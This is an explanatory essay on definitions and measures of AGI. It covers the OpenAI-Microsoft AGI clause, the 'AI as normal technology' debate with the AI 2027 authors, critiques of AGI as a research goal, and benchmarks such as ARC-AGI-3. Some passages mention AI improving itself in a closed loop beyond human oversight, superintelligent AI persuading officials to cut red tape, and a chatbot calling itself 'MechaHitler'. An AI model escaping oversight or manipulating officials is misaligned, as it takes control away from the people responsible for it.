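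Some reports described the test differently. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, a model counts as AGI once it generates at least $100 billion in profit, so the companies would have to wait for the money. OpenAI was expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it then made $20 billion a year, its total profits would reach $100 billion at the end of 2033. But the wording that Willison quotes requires only the ability to generate the profits, so a convincing business forecast might be enough to meet the test years before the profits were made.

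The profit test is a poor definition of general intelligence because profits depend on competition and the price of chips as well as on what a model can do. If several companies had equally capable models, they might cut prices until none made much money, and a system better than people at nearly everything could then fail the test. But the test was added to a definition based on ability, so a narrow but very profitable program would not count as AGI.

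The profit test makes more sense as protection for investors. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine, in a passage that Willison reprints, imagined OpenAI's board building a superintelligence, paying the investors their capped return and saying "bye". Under the test, OpenAI could not cut off Microsoft before it had a system that could earn enough to pay that return. The test also replaced part of a vague definition with a sum of money, but somebody still had to decide whether a system could earn it.

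Reports also differed about whether Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived. Heise online reported that it would, under a rule intended to prevent misuse. A source told The Information, as The Decoder reported, that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell which account was right.

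### The expert panel

The clause affected negotiations even though OpenAI had not declared AGI. In June 2025 The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was refusing to approve OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm because it wanted the clause removed. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft feared OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

The two companies reached a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The table compares the terms OpenAI (2025) announced with the earlier arrangement and with the terms of April 2026.

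| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No process announced |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Exclude AGI, by OpenAI's account | Through 2032, including AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Disputed in reports | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not in the announcement |
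| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Not public | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The panel allowed people outside OpenAI to judge whether the company had reached AGI, and it could also have settled borderline cases. But it could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, and the announcement left out who would serve on the panel, which tests it would use and what share of work a system had to be able to do.

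The definition was still easy to change by accident. Fortune described OpenAI's AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. The Charter does not limit the work to cognitive tasks, and it requires the system to outperform people. A panel using Fortune's version could have verified AGI much earlier than one using the Charter's, because it would not have had to consider work such as plumbing or nursing.

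The agreement also made the verdict matter less, since Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived. But verification would still end OpenAI's large revenue payments, which the companies had agreed to spread over a longer period. It would also end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to confidential research methods. This gave OpenAI good reasons to seek an early verdict and Microsoft good reasons to oppose one.

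Microsoft also gained the right to develop AGI by itself or with other partners, which the earlier agreement had ruled out until 2030, according to The Decoder. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the models would be subject to thresholds for computing power. This gave Microsoft at most a weak reason to welcome a declaration, because the thresholds were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of 2025.

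In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that their own agreement still applied, and that its definition of AGI and its process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The statement did not include the definition, so the public still could not tell whether the panel would have to consider profits.

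### Dates replace the milestone

Two months later, the companies stopped tying the payments to AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage is unchanged, but total payments are capped. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer shares its own revenue with OpenAI.

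The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and Field reported the same for The Verge in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. There is little doubt that the clause no longer applies to the payments. The evidence is weaker that it no longer applies to Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which had depended partly on the panel's verdict and which OpenAI left out of its summary.

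Unlike the AGI clause, an end date of 2030 needs no panel or test, and neither company can bring it forward by changing a definition. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop its payments early by reaching AGI, but it got a limit on the total and more freedom to work with other companies. Microsoft gave up exclusive rights but no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would cut off these payments. OpenAI described the benefit as greater predictability.

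OpenAI's *Our structure* still states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but the page no longer includes a rule about who decides when OpenAI has attained AGI. In September 2026, when Brockman spoke of AGI as having arrived, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft did not depend on whether he was right.

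## 2025: the argument that AGI is not a milestone, and the replies

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and run programs as part of its reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business, called it a "jagged AGI". Other people saw only a modest improvement. A month later the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that whether o3 was AGI mattered much less than it seemed to, because AGI is not a milestone. They thought a company's declaration that it had built AGI, under whatever definition, should not change anyone's plans.

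### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The Manhattan Project had a goal that it would clearly either reach or miss. An explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and its use helped to end the Second World War quickly and changed the balance of power between states. Many people expect AGI to be just as obvious and to have equally sudden effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expected neither. Their argument has five steps:

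1. A technical achievement is a milestone only if people can tell when it has happened and it has immediate consequences.
2. Nobody could observe the arrival of AGI in this way, because no level of ability has special significance.
3. Reaching any such level would have no immediate consequences, because AI changes the economy only as it spreads, which takes decades, and because people decide how much power to give it.
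4. AGI is therefore not a milestone, and a declaration of AGI gives businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to act.
5. Whether a system transforms society depends on what people do after its release, so they could recognise it as AGI only in retrospect.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, later added that people might not know even in retrospect.

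The disagreement over o3 was evidence for the second step. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagined a much more competent version of o3 that could always find the right web page and run any program it needed. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine, and it would meet some definitions of AGI, but it would probably still fail badly at many real tasks. They suspected that people disagree about such systems because different people have different kinds of work in mind, and the gap between general ability and usefulness is much wider in some fields than in others.

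The fourth step is the weakest. An event can justify action long before it has any consequences, and the Manhattan Project itself included one. In December 1942 its physicists produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. This changed little outside the project for more than two years, but a rival government that learned of it would have had good reason to respond. To rule out a similar case for AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor need a further claim, that knowing AGI had been reached would help little in predicting what happens next. They make this claim when they describe the link between a system's properties and its effects as tenuous, and most of their case depends on whether that is true.

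### Impact, internals and behaviour

People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have, but developers who want to know whether they have built it must examine the system. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this mismatch explained why there are so many definitions. They sorted the definitions into three groups, those based on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in controlled tests, and found a serious flaw in each.

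OpenAI's Charter definition belongs to the first group. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it could be very useful, since AI that met it would unquestionably matter. But they thought it described the state of the world, so testing a system for it in a laboratory would be "a category error". Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They thought society should not and would not allow this, so no system could do the whole job, whatever its abilities. They also doubted that testers could imitate real workplaces well enough to show how a system would perform there. If testers couldn't, nobody would know whether AI could do most jobs until it was in use almost everywhere.

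Narayanan and Kapoor think diffusion matters more than new capabilities, but they are not simply arguing that a definition of AGI should count diffusion. They regard definitions based on impact as useless in advance, when businesses and governments have to plan.

The charge of a category error is a little too strong. A driving test lasts less than an hour, but its result is still some evidence of how a person will drive for years. Laboratories can likewise test substantial parts of a job. The medical example also depends on a lack of permission, which Morris and colleagues deliberately left out of their levels. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a rating of this kind provides little information about a system's effects.

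The second group of definitions requires a system to understand cause and effect, or to reason and learn as people do. Researchers can't easily observe these internal processes, so they test behaviour instead, as Turing did. Developers then build machines that pass the tests without the expected inner abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that AI could transform society long before it resembled a person in every respect, so they set these definitions aside.

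The most common definitions of AGI are based on behaviour and usually rely on benchmarks. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. But developers can train a system to do well on the exam without making it useful for much else.

### Four stages with different speed limits

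*AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, had set out Narayanan and Kapoor's model of how AI affects society. They used "normal" to object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They also counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word did not mean unimportant.

The model divides the path from research to social change into four stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, Narayanan gives an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage.

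| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation, which turns them into products | An editor that helps programmers write code | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals use AI to make simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
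| Adaptation, the later part of diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A better model does little to remove the later limits. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. An AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Institutions can also delay a technology that works. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

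Slow adoption can in turn slow invention. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades, because each version had to be safe enough to drive on real roads and collect the data for the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expected many valuable kinds of work to be more like driving than chess.

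Suppose the four stages would take two, three, five and twenty years for some use of AI. If AI made invention, the first stage, ten times as fast, the total would fall only from 30 years to 28.2. The stages overlap in practice, but this is roughly why Narayanan and Kapoor could expect rapid progress in the laboratory and still predict that the economic effects would take decades.

Their argument about safety distinguishes capability, the capacity to do specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. Amodei's account of "powerful AI" includes both. Proving theorems is a capability, but a system can direct experiments or order materials only if somebody gives it the means. Narayanan and Kapoor thought people could limit an AI's power however capable it became. They expected businesses to have strong reasons to supervise AI, and wanted regulation where those reasons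 were too weak.

They also doubted that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Knowledge of how to build models spreads between countries in months, while putting them to use takes decades, so they advised governments to focus on adoption. They left military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission from an argument about power and rivalry between states.

### AI that improves itself and AI that fits in

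Two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a scenario called AI 2027. As Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) describes it, AI agents become better than people at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China begin an arms race. An important difference between the two accounts, according to *Lab vs. Life*, is that superintelligence in AI 2027 develops in relative isolation in a research laboratory, whereas progress in Narayanan and Kapoor's account depends on feedback between research and real use.

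AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI can become decisive before it spreads through the whole economy. The group expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thought the most important users would be AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so few of the usual barriers apply to them. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to lower barriers elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. In the example above, AI that also halved the last three stages would reduce the total to 14.2 years.

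Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI would probably take over more of AI research gradually. AI Futures Project agreed but added, as MIRI did in its reply to OpenAI, that gradual progress can still be very fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learned to improve itself. But they did not think this made AGI a milestone, because a system could meet a definition of AGI and be far from able to improve itself, or could improve itself and be far from meeting the definition. They wanted early warning of self-improvement, which a declaration of AGI would not provide.

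The second reply is that AI requires less reorganisation than earlier technologies did. A factory owner who bought electric motors had to redesign the factory to get the full benefit. AI Futures Project thinks AI is easy to fit into existing work because it is general and in some ways resembles a person. A lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal, without buying a special system or attending a training course. If AI workers eventually learn a job the way a new employee does, companies may be able to adopt them with few changes.

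This is a good reason to expect faster adoption than electricity had, but some barriers remain. A new employee also needs access to records, somebody to check the work and a rule about who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan gives the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, although nobody seems to have identified an ability in which radiologists still beat AI. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Another possibility is that the job includes tasks nobody has thought to test.

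### Whether past adoption is a guide

AI Futures Project also objected to the examples. Software for predicting sepsis or reoffending belonged to the 2010s, when an institution had to buy a specialised system and train its staff to use it. Doctors can now consult a chatbot without asking the hospital. The group thinks the boldest users will determine the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. In 2025 the social network X deployed an untested version of its chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". X soon restored the service, and millions of people kept using it.

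AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that making a product available to everyone is only one step in diffusion, since people may use it rarely or for routine work. Both sides can be right, because bold users can spread a tool quickly and still be unable to change how a hospital treats patients.

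AI Futures Project offers another explanation for why self-driving cars took decades. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group thinks the cars took so long because AI needed far more data than people do. A more efficient learner would need less time on the road, and the group sees no reason why AI must always learn less efficiently than people. In the online discussion of the post, a reader replied that teenagers may be adapting skills of balance and movement that evolution had already provided. If so, their few months of practice are only a small part of the learning involved. But the group's main point still holds, since a limit caused by weak methods may disappear when the methods improve.

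theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a post by a pseudonymous blogger, reduces the dispute to whether AI can come to do everything a person can do, only better. If it can, there will be no jobs left for people, and if it can't, there will be some. This is too simple, since law or custom could keep people in jobs that AI does better. But it does identify a weak point in the comparison with earlier technologies. Electricity could not learn the new jobs that it created.

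The word "normal" also drew criticism. Prospect accepted much of the argument but found AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series of critical perspectives on AI in education, Watters (2026) rejected the label from the opposite side to AI Futures Project. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They had wanted a clear contrast with superintelligence, and had never claimed that AI's social effects would be mild or predictable.

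### A threshold that both sides accept

In July 2025 some members of both groups attended a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) listed eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with the AI 2027 team and published in the magazine *Asterisk*.

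The most important agreement concerned "strong AGI", which the statement defines as AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. It could do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, although the AI 2027 team thought it might stop being normal shortly before then. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed it within the next decade. Before strong AGI, people who lose one task to AI can usually move to another, but strong AGI would by definition learn the new task at least as well as they could.

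This agreement narrows the dispute over milestones considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their framework would fail if AI reached a certain level of ability soon enough. But they regarded strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. They thought developers could not reach it in a laboratory, because the system would have to learn through use in the world, which would slow its progress. AI 2027 assumes that a company could reach it largely by automating its own research. So the two sides disagree less about whether strong AGI would matter than about whether it could arrive before the world had time to adjust.

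The statement's policy proposals are hard to reconcile with the claim that no laboratory result calls for action. Both sides wanted independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that a secret burst of rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous, and possibly catastrophic. To watch for this, a government needs some idea of which results should worry it. Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently say that the warning sign should be self-improvement rather than AGI, but that is an argument for choosing a better milestone.

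The groups still disagreed about the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Three members of the AI 2027 team gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than their estimates when they published their scenario.

### The claims of 2025 in late 2026

In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that general-purpose agents could handle only generative tasks where errors did little harm, and that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. Agents have since gone far beyond this, at least in programming. Narayanan wrote in 2026 that AI was producing essentially all the code at many companies, but that companies still needed software engineers. Teams released software moderately faster, but it was unclear how much users had gained.

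Programming therefore partly supports both sides. Programmers across the profession changed how they work within about a year, much faster than a reader of the 2025 essay would have expected. But the effect on output was far smaller than the share of code written by AI might suggest, as the four-stage model predicts. Poor reliability may be part of the reason. In February 2026, the Berkman Klein Center (2026) described a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy because it had lagged behind. Models have since improved, so this is better evidence about the start of 2026 than the end.

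The essay claimed that a system like o3 could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developer retrained it. It might work out how to use an unfamiliar software library with one user's help, but the next user would have to give it the same help again. theahura suggests that developers can pay people to record themselves doing a task and add the recordings to the next round of training. A developer that did this often could make new skills available to every user, even if the model never learned from experience. This approach would work less well for knowledge that exists only inside one company.

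By 2026 Narayanan relied less on such technical limits. In the same note, he mentioned that agents had shown weak creativity and judgement in open-ended research, but he didn't base his argument on this because developers might soon fix it. He expected AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep the work in between, which is hard to specify but still essential. This argument could hold even if models improve, but it is also harder to test, because almost any work that people still do could count as work in between.

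Some predictions in the joint statement were too cautious. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The discovery was not fully independent, since Alpoge took part, and mathematics needs no laboratory experiments. Even so, the expectation now looks far too low for mathematics. The prediction was about capability, though, and a proof alone doesn't show how fast AI will spread through hospitals or ministries.

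Eighteen months is too short to test a forecast that diffusion will take decades. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expected AI's effects to be limited more by human and organisational change than by its capabilities. Critics of this view think there may be little time left to test it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thought that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that it might not.

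In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from July, Narayanan (2026) stated more clearly what would change his mind. He defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement, and maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But in his note he wrote that people could lose control if AI reached "full" self-improvement, a closed loop without enough points for human oversight. Although he still rejects AGI as a milestone, he now accepts full self-improvement as a threshold that governments should act on, and thinks it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power used in training.

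### AGI as a goal for research

Even if a declaration of AGI were useless to governments, AGI could still be a good goal for researchers, including those who don't expect to reach it. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors also rejected AGI as a research goal, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. Their objection applies to AGI as a direction as much as to AGI as a milestone, because a vague direction can also mislead people.

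Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which researchers use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Another is bad science, because a team that never says exactly what it is testing can later interpret almost any result as progress towards AGI. A third is presenting a choice about values as purely technical. They give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example, since any measure of intelligence has to favour some abilities over others.

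Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the fourth trap a "goal lottery", in which luck or money determines what researchers pursue. For example, graphics chips happened to suit neural networks, and their availability helped revive that line of research. They think that definitions based on economic value and contests for the top benchmark score also reward goals that nobody has properly justified. They extend this criticism to Chollet's ARC benchmarks, even though these are partly intended to encourage more varied research.

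The fifth trap, "generality debt", is the most relevant to the idea of AGI as a direction. Machine learning researchers use "general" in at least eight ways. It can refer to the variety of tasks a system does, the variety of data it handles, or its success on problems unlike those in its training. A system can improve on one of these without improving on another. Developers who promise generality without saying which kind they mean postpone a decision that somebody will have to make. A product that is supposed to work under any conditions is also hard to test under normal operating conditions.

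The last trap is exclusion. A system meant for everybody should reflect the needs of many communities and fields of expertise, but a few companies with enormous computing resources set most of the goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the single goal with specific ones, using more varied methods, and giving a larger role to users, outside experts and the people AI affects.

They acknowledge that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps, and credit Morris and colleagues with bringing disagreements about the term into the open. But they think people value AGI as a goal largely because they hope it will unite the field, and that hope conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the term has acquired too much cultural weight for a careful definition to remove the hype.

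The case is strongest where a research team could easily name a more exact goal. A group that wants a model to detect cancer in scans gains nothing by calling this progress towards AGI. The case is weaker as a diagnosis of the whole field, because all six problems also occur in research unrelated to AGI, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not measure how much the term adds to them. Many specific goals could also miss language models' ability to attempt tasks nobody planned for, which is what makes them so useful. If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better aim than generality for its own sake, but people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about AGI.

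## 2025 and 2026: measuring how far capability has come

If AGI is a direction of progress, researchers need a way to tell which of two systems is further along, and by how much. In 2025 and 2026 they used tests of human mental abilities, puzzles nobody had seen before, tasks rated by how long they take a person, and real freelance jobs. All of these showed rapid progress, but they gave very different impressions of how much remained, partly because small choices about scoring and set-up greatly changed the results.

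### Ten abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* uses a percentage scale on which a well-educated adult would score 100%. The scale covers ten domains of mental ability taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues made each domain worth 10 points. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. They took each group as evidence of an underlying ability.

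| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
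| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and creating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reading, simple reactions | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than its predecessor but gained none in long-term memory storage. The tests in this domain include remembering the gist of a story and applying a user's correction from then on without a reminder, as new employees routinely do. Hendrycks and colleagues test such abilities separately because an AI can often complete a broader task by compensating for a weakness, for example by rereading a long record instead of remembering it.

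The scale leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it could do 57% of what people do. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score does not directly predict automation. The scale also stops at the level of one educated adult. An AI that can prove theorems that no living mathematician could earns the same 10 points as one that is good at school and college mathematics. This limit suits a definition of human-level AI, but it leaves out much of the progress AI made in mathematics in 2026.

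In the table, GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so it was the more advanced system under any weighting, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. Three of the ten domains concern memory, and counting them as one would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 65% but GPT-4's only from 27% to 29%. Aguilera Briones notes that the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, so the people who propose the definition can't change the list to suit a result, but they still choose the weights and the rule for adding up the scores.

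### How the rule for combining scores decides the verdict

Suppose system A scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the last, while system B scores 75 in all ten.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the scores and divide by ten) | 82 | 75 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the tenth root) | 72 | 75 |
| Harmonic mean (divide ten by the sum of 1/score) | 50 | 75 |
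| Minimum (take the lowest score) | 10 | 75 |

System A scores higher than System B on the arithmetic mean but lower on the other three rules. If the threshold for AGI were 80, A would pass only on the arithmetic mean, and B would fail on all four rules. The choice of rule also affects what developers should work on. Raising A's nine strong domains to 100 would add nine points to its arithmetic mean but less than three to its harmonic mean. Raising its weak domain from 10 to 20 would add one point to the arithmetic mean and almost seventeen to the harmonic mean.

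*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for using the arithmetic mean, because it lets great strength in one domain make up for failure in another. The paper instead combines the results of a family of means, from the arithmetic to much stricter ones. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, its total in an early version of the figures, to 24%.

Whether strengths should make up for weaknesses depends on what the score is for. Henry Molaison, an American patient, lost almost all ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, but his IQ remained normal. The minimum rule would imply that he lacked general intelligence, which few people would accept. But he needed care for the rest of his life, and an employer replacing a member of staff would be right to give memory more than a tenth of the weight.

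Strict rules measure progress poorly, though. A zero in any domain makes the geometric mean zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0% despite GPT-5's gains.

Google DeepMind's framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include Morris and Legg, divides general intelligence into ten faculties and keeps their scores separate. Endigest, a service that summarises engineering articles, lists the faculties as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Only some of these match the domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues, although both groups started from research on human minds. The DeepMind list leaves out mathematics and reading and includes social cognition as a separate faculty.

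Researchers first give an AI system tasks for each faculty, including some they have kept from developers. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of the population. Finally, they work out where the system falls within the range of human results, which gives a "cognitive profile" of its strengths and weaknesses. For many skills, comparing a system with the general population sets a lower standard than comparing it with skilled adults, as Morris and colleagues' 2023 levels do.

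A profile avoids the argument about averages and is more useful to a hospital or school that needs particular abilities. But it can rank two systems only when one is at least as good as the other at everything. Many of the tests did not exist yet, so Google launched a public competition to create them. Its announcement, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, still describes AGI as a "key milestone". A profile can't show when a system has reached a milestone unless somebody decides how high each score must be.

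### Learning an unfamiliar game

A system can do well on a list of mental tests because it has practised similar questions. In 2019, François Chollet tried to allow for this by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. His definition takes account of what the system already knew, how much experience it needed and how different the tasks were from anything it had met before. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred thousand, the quicker learner is more intelligent by this definition.

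ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet helped start, applies the idea to AGI, which it defines as being able to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its ARC-AGI benchmarks contain puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In the first two, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved.

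The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark was very hard for AI when it appeared in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% that May, according to Chollet and colleagues' paper on the benchmark. By November, the winner of a public contest with 1,455 teams had reached 24% at 20 cents per task. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, a result from ARC Prize that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

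ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, uses simple games instead of single puzzles. Players get no instructions and have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game, but a typical person would not necessarily get full marks, because solving a game in fewer moves earns a higher score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

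The table shows how quickly AI improved, and how much the results depended on the software around the model.

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up with more memory or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

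The scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and those for Opus 5 come from Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents. Mowshowitz gives the November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

### What counts as the system

A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools the model can use and what it sees of its past work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why ARC Prize's standard harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

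OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off, without changing the model itself. Its score on the public games roughly tripled, while it wrote a sixth as much text.

The effect on GPT-6 Astra was larger still. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six levels of effort, meaning how much it reasoned before answering. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. An adapter that preserved the model's reasoning raised them to between 96.7% and 99.9%, even when it did almost no extra reasoning. Astra could evidently work out the games, so its difficulty with the standard harness was mainly in keeping track of what it had learned.

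The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% to the harness software. OpenAI replies, in effect, that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex already use both settings, so a test without them measures a product that nobody uses. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, one from the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and one from the adapter to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

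The score with preserved reasoning is the fairer of the two for comparison with people, because the human testers could remember, without outside help, what they had just been thinking. It also matters that OpenAI's settings are general and contain nothing about these games. If engineers had written a maze solver for the test, they would deserve part of the credit. In another experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run programs, and it wrote its own maze solver. That is impressive, but the human testers had no computer to program, so ARC Prize did not treat the result as comparable with theirs.

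Comparing an old model on a poor harness with a new one on a good harness also overstates the new model's progress, because it credits the model with both improvements. Memory that lasts for one game would not raise GPT-5's score of zero for long-term storage, which requires a system to keep what it learns.

ARC Prize found that Astra had matched people on efficiency. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people.

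This comparison counts only the experience gained inside the game. Chollet's definition also accounts for earlier experience, and Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People bring years of play and the results of evolution, which are hard to compare with Astra's training. So the result shows that Astra learns a new game as quickly as a person, given what each already knows, but not that it would have become as capable as a person from the same upbringing.

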